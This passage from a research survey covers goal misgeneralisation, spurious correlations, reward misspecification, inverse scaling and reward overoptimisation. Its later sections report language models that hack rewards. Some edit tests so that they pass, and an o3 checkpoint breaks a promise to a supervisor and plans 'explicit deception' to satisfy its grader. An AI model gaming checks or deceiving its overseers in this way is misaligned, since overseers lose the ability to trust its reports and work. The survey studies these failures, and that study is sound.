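Agents keep some proxies for longer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since heading for the exact corner no longer always worked in training. The agents may have kept relying on location because a slightly better proxy, "go to that part of the maze and then look for cheese", would still have worked every time.

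In a second maze, where location didn't help, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward fitted "yellow things" and "lines" equally well.

In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys made an easy proxy because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

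These tests mostly concern agents that had finished training. The researchers did plot average reward during training, and the keys-and-chests agent earned much less on the test levels than on the training levels. But reward alone can't show when a goal changed, since an agent that opens few chests could be chasing keys or lost.

### Tracking behaviour through training

Shah and colleagues describe one proxy that survived very long training and another that an agent dropped while they were tracking it.

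In the first, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster instead. The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always around and shields are valuable. In tests lasting 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

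Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. The short episodes contained some relevant information, because the agents got points for apples and never for picking up shields. This may be why the agents trained on short episodes learned a compromise goal. They collected more shields than the agents trained on long episodes but did not ignore apples.

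In the second example, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, in a world with room for ten trees. If $n$ trees are standing, the chance that a new one grows in the next step is

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of a new tree growing is 30% with ten trees, 22% with five and 9% with one. With none left, it is one in a million, so the agent does best in the long run if it leaves some trees standing. The world never resets, and the agent keeps learning as it acts.

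Tests at many points in training compared the agent's policy with a random policy and with one that chops as fast as possible. At first the agent chopped few trees. As its skill improved, it cut down even the last trees, and most of the 256 copies of the world lost all of them. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to stop when only one to three trees remained, and the trees recovered. By the end, it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more.

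Here an agent did move from a proxy, chopping as fast as possible, to something close to the intended goal. The rules stayed the same, but the agent's growing skill changed the situations it met. While it was clumsy, trees were rarely scarce and chopping faster was always better. Only a skilled agent could cause the shortage that exposed the proxy's flaw. The correction also depended on the damage being reversible. When the minimum growth rate was zero, the trees died out for good.

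### Longer training on the same mix

A cleaner test is to keep the mix of levels fixed and train for longer. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a maze game in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. In most training levels the cheese is on a dish. In the rest, which they call *distinguishing* levels, the cheese and the dish are usually in different places, and reaching the dish first ends the episode without a reward. To make the dish an attractive proxy, they encoded its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once.

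After 200 million steps of ordinary training, agents reliably went for the cheese when at least about 1% of the levels were distinguishing. In two other games, one with cheese in a corner and one with keys and chests, they needed about 10%. The threshold also depended on how prominent the proxy was. When the input encoded the dish only once, agents were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

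The researchers then extended training in the dish game and tested the agents every 100 million steps. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. With smaller shares, further training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps did not stop the agents from pursuing the dish.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the total number of training steps on distinguishing levels, as in the earlier calculation of how much disagreement it takes to remove a proxy. At a share of 0.1%, 200 million steps include roughly 200,000 on distinguishing levels, and at that point the agents still preferred the dish. At 0.01%, 1,500 million steps include about 150,000. Training for much longer might therefore have removed the preference at 0.01% too.

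### Training on the levels with the most regret

Instead of waiting for rare levels to turn up, trainers can look for them. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's own score:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that runs to the dish while the cheese is elsewhere has high regret. *Minimax-regret* training sets up a contest in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest and the agent learns to reduce it.

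Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, 1% of levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy lowers the score by 0.5 on each of them. The average loss is 0.005, so a training process that gets within 0.01 of the best average score could stop while the policy still pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training process's margin of error, some policy that pursues the proxy will count as good enough. They prove that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. An adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, so the average loss would be 0.5, which is fifty times the margin.

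Their second theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable on any mix of levels from the same space. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on every mix.

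The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the adversary can find them. It also applies only to the score, so an agent that pursued reward for its own sake would satisfy it just as well as one that pursued cheese.

In practice, the adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. One method fills the store from ordinary training levels and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies, so a single rare level can produce many similar ones. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. When ACCEL had the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

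Knowing the exact best score is a big advantage, but trainers rarely know it outside small mazes. They can instead use the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, and the adversary underestimates how much better the agent could have done. A proxy goal could therefore go uncorrected if pursuing it keeps the agent from discovering the higher score.

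The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. ACCEL's usual edits moved walls but never separated the cheese from the dish, so they could not help if training contained no distinguishing levels. With edits that could separate the two, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even then.

Choosing levels by low score instead of regret would not work. In the corner game, an adversary that chose the lowest-scoring levels filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, and the agent learned very little. These mazes have zero regret because no agent could score higher on them.

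### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed agents through training in a simpler version of the corner game. The mouse moves on an open 11 by 11 grid, and the cheese is in the top left corner in some levels and in a random cell in the rest. The game has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate each checkpoint's regret exactly and compare its policy with several simple rules.

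With the cheese in a random cell in 60% of levels, training typically went through three stages:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on a shortest route | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The last column gives the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity used earlier for transformers, averaged over 25 training runs. At each change of stage, regret fell quickly and complexity rose quickly, so the agents moved from simpler, worse policies to more complex, better ones. In the third stage, complexity slowly declined again while the policy hardly changed, so the network was still changing internally after its behaviour had settled.

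Elliott and colleagues explain the order by the same Bayesian trade-off that Carroll and colleagues used, with regret in place of loss. The more complicated policy takes over after about $n^*$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}}}{G_{\text{simple}}-G_{\text{complex}}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is complexity and $G$ is average regret. The corner policy loses reward only when the cheese is outside the corner, so the gap in regret is proportional to the share of such levels. Suppose the policy loses 0.5 on each of them. With the complexities in the table, the switch from stage 2 to stage 3 comes at about 5,900 episodes if 60% of levels have the cheese outside the corner, and at about 930,000 if only 0.6% do. These figures only illustrate the theory, because nobody has yet worked out how its episodes correspond to steps of gradient descent.

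Agents do not always go through a corner-seeking stage. The researchers trained 14 or 15 agents in each of twelve set-ups, which differed in the share of levels with the cheese in a random cell and in how much delay reduced the reward. When delay reduced the reward only slightly and 60% or 70% of levels were random, agents went directly from the first stage to the third. But an agent trained only with the cheese in the corner learns to seek the corner and never reaches the third stage.

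This experiment comes closest to the proposed sequence, in which the agent learns the proxy first and the base objective later. However, the agents that went through all three stages trained on a large share of levels with the cheese in a random cell, so the corner rule made frequent mistakes that lost a lot of reward. As with the image classifiers, those mistakes pushed gradient descent strongly towards replacing the rule.

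### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an old goal when later training rewards something else but never penalises the old goal. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned a single target, and the other 96 had a second round of training, usually with a different target. Brown and Young then tested each agent in two-object mazes, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, to see which object it reached first.

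After the second round of training, the agent was still attracted to the colour or shape of the first target, even when the second target had neither. Each training maze in these runs contained only one object, so the agent lost no reward by being interested in anything else. Both rounds lasted 3 million steps, and the reward in the second round was not enough by itself to erase the first goal.

The old goal also affected how the new one formed. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and the new target's other feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change the agent's final preferences considerably. This is evidence of path dependence, though only in small networks with very simple goals. Hubinger's first argument about deceptive alignment requires path dependence, while his second assumes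 there is little or none.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more to their agents than colour, whereas the agent that chose between the gem and the line followed colour. The proxy an agent learns therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the images, and it is hard to predict from intuition about which feature is simpler.

### Habits or objectives?

None of this shows that the agents are learned optimisers. The CoinRun agent may have learned only to keep moving right and jump over things. The mouse that moves up or left at random is following a similar habit. Gopher, a language model, saw ten worked examples with two unknown variables each and then, when told to evaluate 6 + 2, asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues count asking at least one question before answering as a goal, but it looks more like a habit. If the agents have only habits, a change in their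 behaviour is not a change of mesa-objective.

Langosco and colleagues accept that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, but they offer a formal way to tell agents from what they call devices. It tests whether a route is better predicted by assuming that the system is trying to reach a particular square or that it is reacting to whatever is directly in front of it. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the goal's old position came from an agent, and 0.07 for an aimless route.

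However, the researchers generated those routes with simple rules rather than taking them from trained networks. The method also uses only the route. A table listing a direction for every square would produce the same route to the old position, so it would count as an agent even though it runs no search.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) answers the objection with a broader idea of a goal, which includes both explicitly learned reward models that an agent can use to plan and implicit representations that do a similar job in agents that don't plan. Brown and Young's results give this some support. For each agent, they scored every object and used the scores to predict choices between pairs of objects they had left out when calculating the scores. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although nothing in training required the agents' preferences to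 be consistent. However, a stronger habit of approaching crosses than rings would also produce consistent choices.

The CoinRun agent's network has a *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides training, and an *actor*, which chooses the moves. The critic predicted much higher reward near the end of a level, with no clear difference between levels with and without a coin there. This looks like an internal representation of the proxy. But when the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's prediction was highest just in front of the wall, while the actor carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different proxies, so the agent was not choosing its moves to maximise the critic's prediction.

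The difference between a habit and an objective may not matter much for predicting what an agent will do in a new level, but it matters more for how easily training can correct the agent. Training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere can remove a habit of running to the right, but it would not correct a deceptively aligned optimiser.

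## Are larger models less prone to proxies?

Beyond the interpolation threshold, larger networks usually make fewer errors on new data that resembles the training data. Whether they also rely less on proxies depends on the proxy. In experiments since 2020, larger models tend to drop a proxy that is merely easier than the intended behaviour, but they tend to exploit one that fits the training data or the reward better. If their inductive biases were better overall, they should rely less on proxies of either kind, but the experiments do not support this as a general rule.

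### Birds and backgrounds

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image in the Waterbirds dataset combines a bird from one photograph with a background from another. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The 240 exceptions include only 56 images of waterbirds on land, the smallest group in the dataset.

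The background is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in training but is unrelated to the label's meaning. The bird is the *core feature*. A classifier that used only the background would be wrong on just about 5% of images like these, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore sorted test images into four groups by bird and background, and reported the highest error rate in any group. This *worst-group error* would be 100% for the background-only classifier.

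They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. Most blond people in it are women, and blond men make up only 1% of the training data.

With ordinary training, average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error was poor at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Size made a difference once the researchers *reweighted* the loss so that each group counted equally, however few images it had:

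| Dataset | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of models large enough to fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

As in double descent, average error still fell with size on both datasets, but the extra parameters made the classifiers worse on the images where the proxy fails. The large models made no mistakes on the few training images that broke the pattern, so they must have memorised those images.

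### Counting the exceptions

A small classifier has little room to memorise. Reweighting gives more weight to errors on the rare groups, so the classifier has to rely on the bird rather than the background. A large classifier can rely on either and memorise the examples that rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues propose that its inductive bias favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise.

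For example, in their simulated data, the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. That feature had almost no noise, so a model following it had to memorise about 300 exceptions. The core feature was so much noisier that even the best rule using it alone would get about 16% of the examples wrong, or roughly 480. The spurious rule therefore left less to memorise. If the groups were balanced, the spurious rule would leave 1,500 exceptions, while the core rule would still leave about 480. In the experiments, large models did have lower worst-group error than all the small ones when the groups were balanced.

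This complicates the earlier argument that a simplicity bias can work against a proxy because the proxy needs a list of exceptions. That argument assumed that the base objective needed no list. If the intended rule also gets some training examples wrong, perhaps because the inputs are unclear, it needs a list too, and its list may be longer.

Reweighting stops helping large models for a related reason. Once a linear model can fit every example, gradient descent approaches the same solution whatever weight each group has. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such a model can have a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while the error of a model with no spare parameters stays below a quarter. Their proof covers an extreme case, in which at most about one example in 2,000 is an exception.

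The explanation also suggests a remedy: discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. For CelebA this left only 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data. The two had about the same average error. With the groups balanced, larger models had lower worst-group and average error than smaller ones. Whether size helped or hurt therefore depended on which rule the data favoured.

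Strong weight decay also reduced worst-group error in large reweighted models but raised average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. Developers who pick the model with the lowest average test error may therefore pick the one that relies most on a proxy.

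### The right feature behind the wrong one

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got 73.8% accuracy on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, almost as high as for a network trained on balanced data. Another network, trained without any birds on the wrong background, had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on grey backgrounds.

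The fault lay largely in the last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only that layer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to 93% on Waterbirds and from 47% to 88% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on both, because a proxy such as the background in Waterbirds is a useful clue when it matches the label.

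The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which may have taught them about birds. But the researchers also found hidden core features in networks without this pretraining. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, the lower picture was still easy to decode from the network's features. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the lower picture could still be decoded if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or truck.

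This is encouraging for the second half of the proxy-alignment hypothesis, because a model that follows a proxy may already represent most of what it needs to follow the base objective. But learning the right feature did not displace the wrong one, and someone had to supply examples on which the two disagreed. These classifiers also have no objectives of their own, so nobody knows whether changing a learned optimiser's objective would be as easy as retraining a last layer.

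### More capable agents and faulty rewards

The bird labels were correct, but *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents whose reward was itself a poor proxy for what the designers wanted. The paper's "proxy reward" is the base objective, and its "true reward" stands for the intended goal. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations (road traffic, a pandemic, a diabetic patient's blood glucose and the Atari game Riverraid) and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

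In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars joining a highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the slip road and leave it there. Suppose there are 20 cars and merging slows them all from 30 to 27 metres per second. If one car stops instead, the other 19 keep going at 30 and the average is 28.5, so the agent gets a higher reward even though the stopped car's passengers never arrive.

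True reward fell as agents became more capable in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it dropped suddenly when agents switched to a quite different strategy at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions*. Tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most of the simulations.

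Other forms of capability also mattered. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards, then lowered the true reward. Over-optimising a language model against a learned reward model has a similar effect.

Some of these failures are debatable. The larger pandemic agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost true reward because restrictions are politically unpopular when there is no visible illness. The larger glucose agent reduced the patient's health risk but spent more on insulin. When Riverraid agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger ones generally did better on the true reward too.

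These results are consistent with the idea that larger models follow the base objective more closely, as the car on the slip road did. In these cases, greater capability brought behaviour closer to what the reward specified, but the reward still differed from what the designers intended.

### Language models that get worse, then better

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. One winning task added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, asking, for example, whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models guessed, while larger ones tended to answer "dog", as if the "not" were missing. Another task asked models to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. The right answer is 94000, but some larger models consistently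 chose 93786.33, which has two decimal places.

McKenzie and colleagues describe the rounding mistake as a form of goal misgeneralisation. The model does an easier task instead, which they call a *distractor task*. Distractor tasks were one of four causes they proposed, along with memorised text overriding instructions, imitation of human errors, and misleading examples in the prompt.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same 11 tasks to PaLM, a Google model family with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as the contest's largest models. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six, larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones.

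Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the distractor nor the true task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore it. For a question with two possible answers, let $d$ be the share of cases in which the model does the distractor task and $t$ the share in which it does the true one. If it guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-d}{2}.$$

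With some invented shares, this gives:

| Model | True task | Distractor task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Large | 70% | 20% | 75% |

A model that only lacked skill would guess and score about 50%, so accuracy far below that needs another explanation. Wei and colleagues did not test theirs, but one result fits it. When the prompt included one solved example, which makes the intended task clearer, accuracy on three of the four declining tasks became U-shaped as models grew, accuracy on the fourth became flat, and the largest model did better on all four.

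The resemblance to double descent is mostly in the shape of the curve. These language models were far from the interpolation threshold, and larger ones predicted ordinary text better even as they did worse on the contest tasks. The low point depends on how hard the true task is compared with the distractor, and recovery isn't guaranteed. On a task that required ignoring commands hidden in the input, models improved with more training computation up to a point, then got worse as they became better at obeying the commands.

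The distractor account is closer to the proxy-alignment hypothesis than double descent is, because in the account's middle stage models competently perform the wrong task. But it compares separate models. When McKenzie and colleagues followed Anthropic's models through training, they found no common sequence. On three tasks, models of every size got worse as training went on. On another, the largest model's accuracy changed direction several times in a single run.

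### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find tasks on which smaller models do better. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues compared 19 models that answer questions about images. The smaller model clearly outperformed the larger one in 375 of 10,434 comparisons within the same family, or 3.6%. In those cases, accuracy usually went up and down with size instead of falling steadily. But models in one family can differ in training data as well as size, and the study did not test whether proxies were responsible. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which smaller language models beat larger ones, but selecting such problems after seeing the results exaggerates the gap.

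In more direct tests of accidental correlations, size helped little. The Tülu 3 language models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on the same examples. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), all three picked up quirks of those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested models that judge answers about images. Models with 8 billion parameters were more accurate than those with 2 billion, but all sizes did poorly in difficult cases where a shortcut from training no longer worked. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that even the strongest of 15 image-and-text models often relied on spurious cues. Fine-tuning on artificial examples reduced reliance on cues the models hadn't seen before, but lowered overall performance somewhat.

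Reasoning for longer is another way to use more computation, and it doesn't reliably help either. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples with real grades largely corrected this. Performance on the old contest tasks, by contrast, declined little with longer reasoning.

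The evidence on *reward hacking*, where a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, at first looks contradictory. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents some visible tests and kept others hidden. Weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap shrank as capability increased but never reached zero. This gap is an imperfect measure of hacking, since a weak model may fail hidden tests because it can't build the whole program. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less. But in the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, in models that also showed signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept.

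The distractor account can reconcile these results. A very weak model can't find the hack, a stronger one can find it but can't do the real task, and an even stronger one can do the task honestly. Hacking would then depend on how hard the task is for the model. *EvilGenie* raises the possibility that as models improve, hacking only shifts to harder tasks, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five recent models it tested. A larger model's better record on a fixed set of tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave on the harder work people will give it.

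This account also holds only if doing the task as intended gets as much reward as the hack. A correct program passes the visible tests just as a rigged one does, but a car that merges gets less reward than one that stays on the slip road. When the hack gets more reward, greater capability gives a model no reason to stop hacking.

Size can also make a hack harder to remove. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models with known bad habits and trained them further on their own answers. At 7 to 20 billion parameters, this suppressed reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion it never did, and hacking increased on average, although the same training worked better against a spurious correlation at that size. There were only ten runs per habit at 70 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a larger model and a better-designed reward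 each reduced hacking. With the better reward and the largest model, at 32 billion parameters, the hacking rate was still 11.9%.

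## How do the aims of language models change during training?

Studies that follow language models through training find that the models' aims can move closer to what their developers want or further from it. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks has made some models more inclined to satisfy whatever grades them, even against their developers' wishes. Fine-tuning on carefully reasoned ethical advice has had the opposite effect on others. Longer training alone does not guarantee improvement, because much depends on what the training rewards and what else the model has learned.

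### A single peak

Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second network trained on human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model's score is then the base objective, and what people really want is the intended goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the two diverge. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so they could check an answer's true quality at any stage. They then trained other reward models on the gold model's judgements and optimised language models against these imperfect copies.

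True quality rose and then fell, even as the language models got better at pleasing the copies. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The gain in true quality roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the data behind it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments gave no explicit law for the effect of data.

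The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times larger. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 20, and beyond 148 the model is worse than when it began. The curve is concave, so it has one peak and cannot rise again, whereas a double descent curve, plotted as quality instead of error, would rise, fall and then rise again.

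A fitted formula cannot rule out a recovery further along, but a difference from double descent gives a reason not to expect one. In the double descent experiments, the wrong labels were a fixed set of random mistakes. Once a network had fitted them all, extra parameters or training could reduce the harm they did. A reward model scores every answer a language model could give, so there may always be another answer that it overrates, and harder optimisation can find it.

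Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the gold score. The decline can therefore occur without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models that stayed closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

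In these experiments, the models' behaviour first moves closer to what people want and then further away. This doesn't show that the models acquired the aim of pleasing a reward model, because training makes answers that the reward model overrates more likely whether or not the model has learned that it is being scored.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

To find out whether a model aims at reward, researchers have to separate its reasons from its results. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people confuse reward hacking with *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would earn reward and acting on it. A model can do either without the other:

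| | Behaves as intended | Behaves in an unintended way |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about what earns reward | Does not rig the tests, because a grader would probably notice | Rigs the tests, because it expects that to score higher |
| Does not think about reward | Simply writes the program | A boat in a racing game that spins in circles for points |

A developer who looks only at results will see the left-hand column as a success. But the model in the top left behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it rigs the tests. Suppose it believed a grader had a 10% chance of noticing, and that rigging scored 1 if unnoticed and 0 if noticed. Rigging would then have an average score of 0.9, so the model would rig the tests whenever an honest attempt had less than a 90% chance of full marks.

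### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how a language model's aims change. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that trained its capabilities without any safety training. A longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives further details.

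The researchers changed what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, to see whether its behaviour would change too. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if a claim about the grader were true, and trained the model to predict their text. They did this instead of stating the claim in a prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or suspected a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

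Teaching a model a single belief was not enough to identify its aim. If a model learns that the grader likes one style of code and then starts to use it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like that style too. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style. It decided that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

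The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other in each comparison. Where the grader was one of them, one copy of a model learned that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

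The gap is 1 for a model that always sides with the grader, −1 for one that always sides with the other authority, and 0 for one that ignores both.

The researchers began with three harmless features of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Three of the four authorities were the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation, which served as a control because the model had little reason to care about it. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

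Averaged over all the tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever authority it conflicted with. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap between the two authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but weaker and less consistent on longer exercises and on coding tasks that involved moral dilemmas.

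### Promises kept and broken

Quotation marks matter to nobody, so the researchers also tried honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

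| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Because a rate near 0% can't fall much further and a rate near 100% can't rise much further, the researchers generally compare log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On that scale the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. They found the same pattern in a second task, where the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

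In one run, the late checkpoint understood what its developers wanted but did something else. It recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make the grader's unit tests fail, and planned what it called "explicit deception".

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Apparently, it already behaved by default as though the grader rewarded finishing. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, probably because they all made honesty more prominent.

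### How far the o3 result reaches

The researchers tested the measure on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after training one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short problems, the measure identified the right authority every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the copy trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. The researchers attribute this error to that copy's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

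They also obtained two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one style feature, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

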